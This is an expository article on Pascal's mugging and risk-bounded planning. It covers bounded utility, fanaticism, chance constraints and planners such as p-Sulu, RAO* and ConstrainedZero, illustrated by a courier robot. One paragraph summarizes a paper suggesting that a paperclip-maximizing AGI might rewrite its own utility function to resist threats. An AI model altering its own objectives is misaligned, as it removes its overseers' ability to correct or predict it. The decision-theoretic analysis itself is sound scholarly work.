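# Capping the Probability of Harm and Discarding Improbable Gains in Planning Agents

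## Expected reward, unbounded utility and Pascal's mugging

A planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting their possible outcomes and comparing plans by a stated rule. The usual rule ranks plans by expected reward, the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. This works well for ordinary stakes but can go wrong when probabilities are very small. If rewards can grow large enough, an event with a chance of one in a billion billion can outweigh everything that is likely to happen, and anyone who can put such an event into the calculation can steer the planner. Engineers mostly worry about improbable harms and cap their probability. Some philosophers would instead change the expected-reward calculation itself by leaving out very improbable payoffs.

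### How a planner ranks policies

A fixed list of moves is of little use to a robot whose wheels slip, so a planner chooses a policy, a rule that tells it what to do in each situation it may reach. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$ as

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the probability-weighted average over every course of events the policy could produce. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

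*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a small example of how rewards and penalties determine the risk an agent takes under this rule, without anyone specifying a level of risk. An agent crosses a grid of three rows and four columns towards an exit worth 1. A second exit, beside the shortest route, is worth −1. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. If the penalty for each step is 0.04, the best policy is to take the long way round and stay clear of the bad exit. If the penalty is between about 0.09 and 0.43, the best policy is to take the shortcut and accept the chance of slipping into the bad exit. Above roughly 1.63, it is to head for the nearest exit, even when that is the bad one.

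*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes expected-utility maximization as the standard assumption about instrumental rationality in machine learning and AI safety, and stresses that it is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) traces the assumption partly to "coherence theorems", which derive expected-utility maximization from axioms about preferences. It also notes that reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, builds in an explicit objective by scoring actions with a numerical reward.

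### Bounded and unbounded utility

Utility is the number that the planner averages. In the simplest case, it is the total reward. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) distinguishes expected value theory, which averages value, from expected utility theory, which averages some increasing function of value. That function may flatten out, so that huge amounts of extra value add hardly any utility.

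Utility is bounded if there are two fixed numbers, one that no outcome's utility exceeds and one that no outcome's utility falls below. Even then, there need not be a best outcome, since better and better outcomes can approach the upper number without reaching it, as Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Utility is unbounded upward if, for any finite number, some outcome has a higher utility, and unbounded downward if, for any finite number, some outcome has a lower one. Utility can be unbounded in one direction and bounded in the other, and it can be unbounded even if every outcome has finite utility.

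Textbook planners mostly have a built-in limit on total reward. *Making Complex Decisions* requires the reward in each state to stay within some limit $R_{max}$, and usually multiplies later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each step of delay. (This discounts rewards for delay, which is separate from discounting probabilities.) With this discounting, the total cannot exceed $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. If the reward is at most 10 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 1,000.

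Unbounded utility arises from aims that add up value. Wilkinson's main case is totalism, the view that the value of an outcome is proportional to the total value of all the lives it contains, with no upper limit. The economist Robert Aumann, whom Tarsney quotes, found the consequences of unbounded utility hard to accept. A person with such a utility function would give up a long, happy and useful life for a $10^{-100}$ chance of some sufficiently good prize, even if he would die if he didn't win it.

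### The mugging as a threat

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to act as if God exists, because a believer gains heaven if God exists and loses only some time and effort if not. Much of the criticism of this wager concerns the infinite value of heaven. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) presents a version that needs no infinities.

A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very fast growth. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all threes, with that many levels. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

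Yudkowsky argues that even if larger threats are less probable, their probability does not shrink fast enough to offset the larger stakes. He relies on Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which the probability of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes can grow much faster than the description lengthens.

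A commenter under the post objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. That is enough to defeat the objection, because any imbalance between the two probabilities, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky also considered penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but he called this a hack and observed that it would equally favour the belief that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. He would not have paid, but he had no theory to explain why not. He worried that a program that decides only by this calculation would have no other grounds for dismissing the stranger, as a person would.

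*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers the same threat against a machine that maximizes paperclips. A stranger claims to control an infinitely large universe and threatens to destroy all the paperclips in it. The machine gives in even if the threat has a probability of only $10^{-12}$. The paper also suggests that the machine might rewrite its own utility function to become immune to such threats.

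Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the puzzle with Peter de Blanc and others in 2006. De Blanc (2007) then proved a worse result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, that expected utility can fail to converge when utility is unbounded. The paper considers an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its data, with a computable lower limit on each probability. The agent's expected utility is an infinite sum with one term per hypothesis. As $n$ grows, the largest output that any of the first $n$ programs produces overtakes every computable function infinitely often, so it also overtakes the rate at which the probabilities can shrink. If utility is computable and unbounded, infinitely many terms of the sum therefore have a size of at least 1, and the sum does not converge.

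De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If utility is unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined; if it is unbounded below, either minus infinity or undefined; if both, undefined. Such an agent cannot rank policies by expected utility, even without a mugger. De Blanc mentions several ways out, such as considering fewer hypotheses, and thinks that bounded utility may be the simplest. The theorem depends on that enormous space of hypotheses. A planner with a short list of finite outcomes always has a well-defined expected utility, and its only problem is that paying the mugger maximises it.

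### The mugging as a promise

Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging* turns the threat into an offer and uses numbers small enough to check by hand. The victim is Pascal, whose utility is unbounded and who values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to pay Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. When Pascal refuses, the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal refuses again, because the larger the sum, the less likely the mugger is to have it.

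So the mugger claims magic powers instead. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has them at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that he both has them and will use them to keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion, or $10^{-16}$. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or $10^{18}$. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

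Pascal's first answer was the good one, and the mugger's success depends on his dropping it. If the probability of delivery falls at least as fast as the offer rises, no offer becomes attractive. Once the dialogue introduces magic, Pascal leaves the probability at $10^{-16}$ whatever the mugger offers. It isn't obvious that he has to. Yudkowsky's argument about short programs is a reason to think that some careful reasoners would be stuck in a similar position, but the mugging needs this premise about probabilities as well as the one about unbounded utility.

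Pascal's mugging can also work without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a mugger accosts a descendant of Pascal in a pub, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny probability that an everyday action affects it.

### Positive and negative fanaticism

The mugger exploits what philosophers call fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the view that for any probability above zero and any finite value $v$, some finite value $V$ is large enough that a gamble yielding $V$ with that probability, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting $v$ for certain. He defends the view and lists two usual ways to reject it, bounding the utility function and ignoring outcomes with small enough probabilities.

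His definition covers only gains. Tarsney splits the idea into two theses about what rationality requires. Each begins with any two outcomes, one better than the other, and any probability $p$ above zero.

According to Narrow Positive Fanaticism, there is some third outcome so good that the agent must prefer a gamble on it to getting the better of the original two outcomes for certain. The gamble gives the third outcome with probability $p$ or more, and the worse of the original two otherwise. In Pascal's mugging, the third outcome is what the mugger promises.

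Narrow Negative Fanaticism holds that some third outcome is so bad that the agent must accept the worse of the original two for certain rather than take the better one with a chance of $p$ or more of the third. This corresponds to the threat in Pascal's mugging, where the victim accepts a small certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a vast one.

An agent can satisfy one thesis without the other. If its utility has a ceiling but no floor, it will wave away every sufficiently improbable promise and still pay up when someone threatens it. A proposed cure therefore needs testing on both. (Tarsney's "narrow" marks the restriction to choices between a sure outcome and a gamble with two possible results. Choices between two uncertain prospects raise further difficulties.)

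### A courier robot meets the mugger

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a city. Its designer has given it a risk budget of 0.001, meaning that the probability of a crash on any run should be no higher than 0.001. A normal delivery earns a reward of 10 and has a crash probability of 0.0004. The rewards don't include a penalty for crashing.

A stranger stops the robot and makes one of three proposals.

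- **Promise.** The robot hands over the parcel and earns nothing for it, but gains a $10^{-20}$ chance of a reward of $10^{30}$. The crash probability stays at 0.0004.
- **Risky promise.** The offer is the same, but to collect, the robot must cross a motorway, which raises the crash probability to 0.01. The overall chance of the reward is still $10^{-20}$.
- **Threat.** If the robot refuses and delivers as usual, there is a $10^{-20}$ chance of a loss of $10^{30}$. If it hands over the parcel, it earns nothing and the danger disappears. The crash probability is 0.0004 either way.

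The promise is worth $10^{-20} \times 10^{30} = 10^{10}$ in expectation, a billion times as much as the delivery. The threat has an expected value of $-10^{10}$, so refusing yields $10 - 10^{10}$, or about minus ten billion, and handing over the parcel yields 0. An expected-utility maximizer whose utility equals the reward gives up the parcel in both cases.

| Choice | Crash probability | Expected reward | Expected utility with limits of ±1,000 |
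|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 0.0004 | 10 | 10 |
| Accept the promise | 0.0004 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{-17}$ |
| Accept the risky promise | 0.01 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{-17}$ |
| Refuse the threat and deliver | 0.0004 | $10 - 10^{10}$ | just under 10 |
| Give in to the threat | 0.0004 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a crash penalty to the reward does not solve the problem of the risky promise. The motorway adds 0.0096 to the crash probability, so the penalty would have to exceed about a trillion before the robot refused the offer. With a penalty that large, an ordinary delivery would have an expected penalty of about 400 million, and the robot would never leave the depot. The mugger could also outweigh any fixed penalty by promising a larger reward.

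The last column shows the effect of limiting utility. Utility here equals reward between −1,000 and 1,000 and stays flat beyond that range. The promised $10^{30}$ then counts as 1,000, and a $10^{-20}$ chance of it is worth $10^{-17}$. The threatened loss shrinks in the same way, so the robot refuses in all three cases and delivers its parcel. The mugger no longer gains anything by making the promise or threat larger. He would have to convince the planner that his story had about a 1 percent chance of being true, and with a probability that high, listening to him may be sensible.

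Capping utility at a fixed limit is probably enough for a parcel robot. It is less suitable for a planner that has to weigh lives, because every loss beyond the limit counts the same, which Tarsney finds implausible. A utility function that keeps rising towards its limit avoids this problem, but near the limit each further improvement adds almost nothing. Tarsney gives the example of someone who thinks early human extinction is unlikely and otherwise expects a very good future. Under bounded utility, this person will tend to prefer even a tiny cut in the extinction risk to saving a life for certain, because the saved life would most likely be added to a world whose utility is already close to the limit. A bound therefore prevents Pascal's mugging but still lets tiny differences in probability decide some choices.

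A designer who wants to keep utility unbounded has to change the decision rule instead. Under a chance constraint, the planner still ranks policies by expected reward but considers only those whose probability of failure is at most a chosen threshold, here 0.001. Under probability discounting, the planner treats sufficiently small probabilities, such as the mugger's $10^{-20}$, as zero before comparing its options.

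## Chance constraints: how a planner caps the probability of failure

To apply a chance constraint, a designer must first declare which states and actions are unacceptable. These form the failure set, which for the courier robot contains crashes.

### The formal rule

A robot rarely knows exactly where it is or what the traffic around it is doing. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the robot takes an action, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the sensors return a noisy reading. Because the robot never sees the state itself, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. After each reading it raises the probability of the states that made the reading likely and lowers the rest. The policy chooses actions based on this belief.

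Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, define the chance-constrained problem, which in simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big[(s_t,a_t)\in F\ \text{for some}\ t\ge 0\big]\le\Delta$$

The first line is the ordinary expected reward, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount for delay. In the constraint, $s_t$ is the true state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the robot's action and $F$ is the failure set. The bracket is the event that the robot enters $F$ at any step from step 0 onward. The probability of this event is the policy's execution risk, which must not exceed $\Delta$ (0.001 for the courier). Both the expected reward and the execution risk depend on the policy $\pi$ and the robot's initial belief.

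The factor $\gamma$ does not appear in the constraint, so a crash at step 500 counts as much against the budget as a crash at step 1, even if a delivery at step 500 is worth very little.

Setting $\Delta$ to zero is rarely practical. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* that there is typically some chance of a disturbance large enough to push a vehicle into an obstacle. Requiring zero risk would then rule out every plan that moves the vehicle.

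### Safety-first rules in economics

Economists proposed similar rules for risky decisions in the 1950s and 1960s. *Safety First Programming* (Watts, Atwood and colleagues, 1989) describes three of them for a person who does not want an uncertain income $z$ to fall below a goal $g$. Roy (1952) minimized $\Pr(z<g)$, the probability of a shortfall. Kataoka (1963) fixed the acceptable probability of a shortfall and found the highest goal that met it. Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, fixed both the goal and the acceptable probability, and maximized expected income within those limits.

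Telser's rule is a chance constraint in which failure means low income. A planner following it gives up expected income only until the probability of a shortfall is within the limit, whereas one following Roy's rule gives up any amount for the slightest reduction in that probability. In an example from Watts and colleagues with an income goal of \$95,000, the best achievable expected income is \$154,074 if no risk of a shortfall is acceptable, \$158,232 with a limit of 10 percent, and \$161,088 with a limit of 20 percent.

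Charnes and Cooper's chance-constrained programming (1959) brought probabilistic limits into general optimization problems. Ono and colleagues cite it as a source of the kind of model their planner uses, in which a vehicle responds linearly to its controls and random disturbances affect its motion.

A planner can treat a limit on low payoffs as a chance constraint, just as it treats a limit on crashes. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) considers a planner that must reach a minimum payoff with a given probability. Its motivating example compares a policy that has a 1 percent chance of yielding 10,000 with one that has a 99 percent chance of yielding 100, where both otherwise yield nothing. The first has the higher expected reward, 100 against 99. To turn the minimum payoff into a chance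 constraint, the paper adds the time and the reward so far to the description of each state. The designer can then put the states that finish with too little reward in the failure set.

### Penalties, expected costs and failure probabilities

A designer can also discourage crashes without a chance constraint, either by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the robot crashes or by using an expected-cost constraint, which caps a policy's average cost. Suppose the courier can reach its customer by two routes that earn the same reward.

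| Route | Possible mishap | Probability | Cost of mishap | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley | Scrapes a bollard | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Ring road | Collides at speed | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 1 |

If the designer subtracts the cost from the reward, both routes lose 1 on average, so the planner scores them equally. An expected-cost limit of 1 permits both. If any contact counts as failure, a chance constraint of 0.001 forbids the alley, where the robot makes contact on one run in a hundred, and permits the ring road.

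The constraint counts failures without regard to their severity, so here it steers the robot away from scratched paint and towards a small chance of a serious collision, which isn't obviously better. The designer could count only collisions at speed as failures, but then both routes would satisfy the constraint. A chance constraint works best when all the failures it covers are about equally bad, or when the designer caps each kind of failure separately.

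Ono and colleagues object to penalties because a penalty cannot guarantee any particular failure probability. With a penalty of 2,000 per crash, the planner accepts an extra 0.001 of crash probability whenever it gains more than 2 in extra reward. The overall crash probability therefore depends on which rewards happen to be available, and the designer learns it only after solving the problem. A chance constraint rules out any policy whose failure probability exceeds the limit, regardless of its reward.

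They similarly object that constrained Markov decision processes, the standard framework for expected-cost constraints, can bound only the expected value of costs. But if the cost is 1 the first time the robot fails and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of failure, so bounding one bounds the other. Chatterjee and colleagues use this kind of translation in their own algorithm, which ends by solving a constrained Markov decision process.

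The equivalence no longer holds if the planner discounts later costs, as many expected-cost planners do. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a crash at the start. A policy could then be almost certain to crash eventually and still satisfy a tight limit on discounted cost.

### Splitting a risk budget among steps

Ono and colleagues built the p-Sulu Planner for vehicles that move through continuous space. Their main example is a small automated aircraft carrying a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. The passenger wants to spend time over a scenic area and accepts up to a 1 percent chance that the plane will miss one of the trip's goals. The limit for entering a no-fly zone or a storm is 0.0001 percent.

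The difficulty is that the limit covers the whole flight. To check it exactly, the planner would have to compute the probability that the aircraft stays on the right side of every boundary at every time step, and there is no closed formula for this. The p-Sulu Planner uses Boole's inequality instead. According to this inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. The planner gives each boundary at each time step a share $\delta_i$ of the total budget, and makes sure that the shares add up to no more than $\Delta$:

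$$\mathbb{P}[\text{any violation}]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{P}[\text{violation } i]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i\;\le\;\Delta$$

If every share holds, so does the cap on the whole flight, and this is true even when the violations are correlated.

The planner then converts each share into a distance. If the error in the aircraft's predicted position is Gaussian (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most $\delta_i$ so long as the planned path keeps a margin of

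$$m_i=\sigma_i\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta_i)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A smaller share of the risk requires a wider margin. Once it has the margins, the planner no longer needs to reason about probabilities. It has an ordinary path-planning problem in which the walls are a little thicker than they really are.

The shares of risk need not be equal, and Ono and colleagues explain why with a racing car that must keep its chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent. Cutting close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so the car should take most of its risk at the corner. Suppose there are ten time steps, one of them at the corner, and the car's position is uncertain by 10 centimetres. An equal split allows each step a risk of 0.0001 and requires a margin of 37 centimetres throughout. If the other nine steps are allowed only 0.00001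 each, the corner can have 0.00091 without changing the total of 0.001. The margin then falls to 31 centimetres at the corner and rises to 43 elsewhere.

When there are no obstacles and the timing is fixed, the planner can optimize the path and the shares together as a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably. With obstacles and flexible timing, it searches through combinations of convex problems and discards those that cannot beat the best plan found so far.

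Boole's inequality makes the planner somewhat too cautious, because it counts a flight twice if it violates two boundaries. In the worst case, all $N$ violations happen together, and the true failure probability is only $\Delta/N$. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be much closer to the opposite case, in which the violations hardly overlap. If the violations are independent and the cap is 1 percent, the true failure probability is about 0.99 percent.

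The Gaussian assumption may be a larger source of error. The margin of 43 centimetres in the racing example is more than four standard deviations, and a designer will seldom have enough data to know how often errors that large occur. If strong gusts are more common than the bell curve implies, the car's probability of failure will exceed the cap even though the calculation is correct. Ono and colleagues tested the planner on simulations of the aircraft and of a cargo spacecraft approaching a space station, which shows that the method is workable but leaves open how often such large errors occur in practice.

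### Caps per step, per plan and per mission

A limit of 0.001 on each step is much weaker than a limit of 0.001 on the mission. If a mission has 1,000 independent steps and each has a failure probability of 0.001, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

If the whole mission's failure probability is capped at 0.001, the average step can have a failure probability of only about one in a million. Risk also accumulates across missions. Each of the courier's ordinary deliveries has a crash probability of 0.0004, well within its budget for a single run, but over 1,000 runs the probability of at least one crash is about 33 percent.

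Replanning can push a mission's total risk above its cap even when every plan stays within its allowance. Most robots plan a short distance ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again with fresh sensor readings. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, consider a mission of $T$ steps with a cap of $\alpha$ and a planner that looks $N$ steps ahead. Suppose each plan is allowed a proportional share of the risk, $\alpha N/T$. A plan can put all of that risk in its first step and none in the later ones. The robot takes the first step, replans and receives a new allowance, so the total risk over the mission can reach $\alpha N$. With a cap of 0.001 and a planner that looks ten steps ahead, the actual limit is 0.01.

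Huang and colleagues limit the total risk of a mission by giving the robot a risk budget. The planner subtracts the risk of each action the robot takes and can plan only with what remains. The designer may also add a small amount $\delta$ to the budget at every step, so that the bound for a mission of length $T$ becomes $\rho_0+\delta T$, where $\rho_0$ is the initial budget. If no plan fits the remaining budget, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the planner reserves enough of the budget in advance to cover the risk of stopping. The researchers tested the method in two driving simulations and demonstrated it on a heavy autonomous truck.

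The guarantee depends on which outcomes count as failures. Huang and colleagues treat a stationary vehicle as safe, so another car hitting the stopped truck doesn't count as a failure. Without a safe state like this, a robot that had used up its risk budget might have no permitted action left.

### Searching for the best permitted policy

Chance-constrained problems are hard to solve even with a known model and few states. In an ordinary planning problem, the best action in a given state doesn't depend on what the robot would do in other states. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) explains that with a chance constraint it does, because the risk from the robot's actions in those states counts toward the same cap on the probability of failure.

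Suppose the courier is equally likely to find the road dry or wet. A shortcut has a crash probability of 0.0004 on a dry road and 0.0018 on a wet one, and the long way round is safe. A policy that takes the shortcut in both conditions has an execution risk of 0.0011, just over the budget. A policy that takes it in only one condition stays within the budget. Whether the courier may take the shortcut on a dry road therefore depends on what it would have done on a wet one, even though it will face only one of the two.

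The RAO\* algorithm (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) reduces the search by discarding dangerous branches early. It looks ahead through the robot's possible future beliefs and keeps an optimistic estimate of the risk in parts it has not yet explored. It can drop a branch if even the optimistic estimate exceeds the risk limit. The paper applies RAO\* to restoring power supplies and to autonomous scientific agents. The algorithm considers only policies without randomization, although randomized ones can sometimes earn more reward.

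Optimism about unexplored branches is safe if the search finishes, but risky if it has to stop early. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a small problem with the failure probability capped at two-thirds, in which RAO\*, stopped early, returns a policy with an estimated failure probability of one-quarter and a true one of at least three-quarters. Their own algorithm starts by assuming that failure is certain and lowers the estimate as it finds successful paths. A robot that has to act before the search finishes needs a pessimistic estimate like this.

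Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, criticize the chance constraint for averaging over the robot's possible future observations. In the courier example, taking the shortcut only when the road is wet has an execution risk of 0.0009 at the start, which is within the budget. But once the robot sees a wet road, it takes the shortcut despite a crash probability of 0.0018. RAO\* partly deals with this by reapplying the constraint from each later belief, which would forbid the shortcut on the wet road. Zhitnikov and Indelman go further and require that, with a chosen probability, every belief the robot passes through is safe enough.

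The case for their version depends on what the cap is for. An operator who cares only about the number of crashes per thousand runs can accept the average, but a passenger about to be driven down the wet road may not.

### ConstrainedZero

By 2024, researchers had combined chance constraints with the methods behind AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. ConstrainedZero, by Moss and colleagues, extends BetaZero, an earlier planner for POMDPs. It replaces the penalty that BetaZero puts in the reward to discourage failure with a target failure probability $\Delta_0$.

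A neural network takes a summary of the robot's belief and outputs an estimate of future reward, a suggestion of which actions to try, and an estimate of the probability of failure. It learns the failure estimate from simulated runs. When a run ends in failure, the steps leading up to it also count as failures in the training data.

When it has to act, the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. For each action it combines the immediate failure probability $p$ with the network's estimate $p'$ for the rest of the run:

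$$p+\delta(1-p)p'$$

The robot can fail now, or survive and fail later. The designer can use the weight $\delta$ to make later failures count less, although the formal constraint does not allow this. The planner averages the resulting risk estimate over its simulations and looks for the most promising action whose average risk is below a threshold.

The threshold starts at the target and changes during the search. It rises when the action just explored is riskier than the current threshold allows, and falls slightly otherwise. With a target of 0.01, each upward step is 99 times as large as a downward one. The planner also keeps the threshold at or above the target, and high enough that at least one action is always available. It can therefore accept an action whose estimated failure probability is above the target.

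Moss and colleagues compared this version with one that had a fixed threshold on three simulated tasks, using 100 random seeds for each. In LightDark, a robot moves along a line and must stop near the origin, but it can see its position clearly only in a lit area some distance away. Stopping in the wrong place is a failure. The second task, modelled on the ACAS X system, is avoiding collisions between aircraft. The third is injecting carbon dioxide underground without a leak.

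| Task | Target failure rate | Adaptive threshold: failure rate | Adaptive threshold: return | Fixed threshold: failure rate | Fixed threshold: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 0.01 | 0.01 | 13.07 | 0.66 | 27.47 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.03 | −1.00 |
| Carbon storage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.62 | 0.69 | 6.18 |

Surprisingly, a threshold the planner can relax produces fewer failures than a fixed one. One likely explanation is that when every action appears too dangerous, a fixed threshold forbids them all. The program multiplies the score of each forbidden action by zero, so all the actions tie and the search cannot identify the least bad one. An adaptive threshold lets the search keep comparing them.

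The fixed version's higher returns in LightDark most plausibly came from stopping early and guessing, while the adaptive version first travelled to the light. A correct stop earns 100, discounted for delay, and a wrong one carries no penalty, because ConstrainedZero leaves it out. The fixed version stopped correctly on about a third of its runs and averaged about 81 on each of those, while the adaptive version averaged about 13 on each success. The higher returns therefore don't mean that the fixed version was better at the task. Without the penalty, only the constraint keeps the planner from guessing early.

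Moss and colleagues also tried looking one step ahead and choosing actions solely by the network's failure estimate, a method close to Roy's rule. In carbon storage, this produced no failures and a return of zero. In LightDark, it failed on 80 percent of runs, so a planner that aims only at safety can still be unsafe if it doesn't look far enough ahead.

In LightDark, ConstrainedZero also did better than BetaZero across penalties from 10 to 1,000. BetaZero performed well with some of these penalties, but the designer had to try several to find out what failure rate each produced.

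These results are weak evidence about very small probabilities. A failure rate of 0.01 over 100 runs is a single failure, compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that the courier meets its limit of 0.001. The method also does not guarantee that the planner meets its target. There is a proof that thresholds adapted this way converge, but Moss and colleagues acknowledge that approximations in the planning may still cause deviations.

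### Planners from 2026

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) concerns a robot on a known map that sometimes slips sideways and cannot recover from a crash. The probability of surviving a route is the product of the survival probabilities along it. The paper's chance-constrained variant replaces these probabilities with their negative logarithms, which can be added like distances. Finding the safest route then becomes a shortest-path problem, which fast algorithms have been able to solve for decades.

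*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) keeps expected return as the objective but replaces each step's average cost with its conditional value at risk, the average over the worst α% of cases, for a chosen α. An existing planner can use the method by changing only its cost calculation. The method makes the robot avoid possibly dangerous states more strongly, but it doesn't cap the probability of failure over a mission.

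*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) considers a planner that has only an approximate model of its vehicle and must complete its task on the real vehicle with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It uses sample problems instead of the Gaussian assumption in the p-Sulu Planner. This guarantee is weaker because the probability is an average over the kinds of problem the robot may meet. For example, a planner that never fails on nine problems out of ten and fails half the time on the tenth satisfies a 5 percent limit on the probability of failure.

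## What a mugger can get from a chance-constrained planner

The courier robot has a risk budget of 0.001, and an ordinary delivery uses 0.0004 of it. Whether the chance constraint protects the robot from the stranger depends on how each of his proposals affects the probability of a crash.

### The promise

Handing over the parcel leaves the crash probability at 0.0004, so the constraint permits the robot to accept or refuse the mugger's offer. The planner picks the option with the higher expected reward. That is $10^{10}$ for accepting and 10 for delivering, so the robot gives up the parcel.

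A tighter budget doesn't help, because accepting the promise has the same crash probability as an ordinary delivery. With a budget below 0.0004, the robot would turn the stranger down, but it would also stop delivering parcels.

The stranger can also repeat the offer. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend warns Pascal about a gang of muggers who ask each victim for his utility function and his probability that they are honest, then name a prize large enough to outweigh the loss of his wallet. Pascal welcomes the news because he can expect even more utility tomorrow. A courier that accepts the promise on 1,000 runs loses parcels worth 10,000 in total and has about a $10^{-17}$ chance of ever receiving the prize.

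The friend then suggests that Pascal allow for mistakes in his probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers have a $10^{-16}$ chance of being honest and the other half a $10^{-20}$ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. Each mugger offers a prize that would be worth one and a half wallets in expectation if Pascal's guess were right. When he guesses $10^{-16}$, the offer's true expected value is about 0.75 wallets, so he should refuse. When he guesses $10^{-20}$, the mugger has to name a prize 10,000 times larger, and the true expected value is about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to pay only the muggers who seem less honest.

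In Russell's dialogue, allowing for error changes how large a prize has to be, but some prize is always large enough. The courier would refuse only if the correction cut the courier's estimate of $10^{-20}$ by a factor of a billion, and the stranger could then add nine zeros to his offer.

### The risky promise

Crossing the motorway raises the crash probability to 0.01, ten times the budget, so a planner that must either accept or refuse outright will refuse. It refuses whether the prize is $10^{30}$ or $10^{300}$, because the prize doesn't appear in the constraint.

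A planner that may randomize can do something in between. Suppose it accepts with probability $q$, as if by tossing a weighted coin, and otherwise makes its delivery. The largest $q$ that the constraint permits satisfies

$$0.0004(1-q)+0.01q=0.001$$

which gives

$$q=\frac{0.0006}{0.0096}=0.0625$$

The robot accepts the stranger's offer one time in sixteen. This policy has an expected reward of about 625 million, so the planner gives the motorway the highest probability the constraint allows. If the stranger appears on 1,000 runs, the robot loses about 62 parcels and has an average of one crash instead of 0.4.

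If the robot could also wait by the roadside with no risk and no reward, it would stop making deliveries. It would cross the motorway on 10 percent of runs and wait on the rest, for an expected reward of a billion. An ordinary delivery also risks a crash, and the same crash probability brings far more expected reward on the motorway.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, describe randomized policies as strictly more powerful than deterministic ones when risk is capped. Without a cap, randomizing has no advantage, because every ordinary Markov decision process has a best policy that doesn't randomize (*ReLOAD*, 2023). A mixture of two policies has an expected reward between theirs, so it can't beat the better one. But a cap may forbid the higher-reward policy by itself and still permit a mixture of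 it with a safer one.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver whose chance of failure must not exceed 1 percent. Path A costs 20 and fails 0.5 percent of the time, and path B costs 10 and fails 1.5 percent of the time. The driver can't always take B, but can toss a fair coin to choose between the paths, which costs 15 on average and fails exactly 1 percent of the time. The paper also proves that with a single constraint, a mixture of two policies is always enough to reach the optimum.

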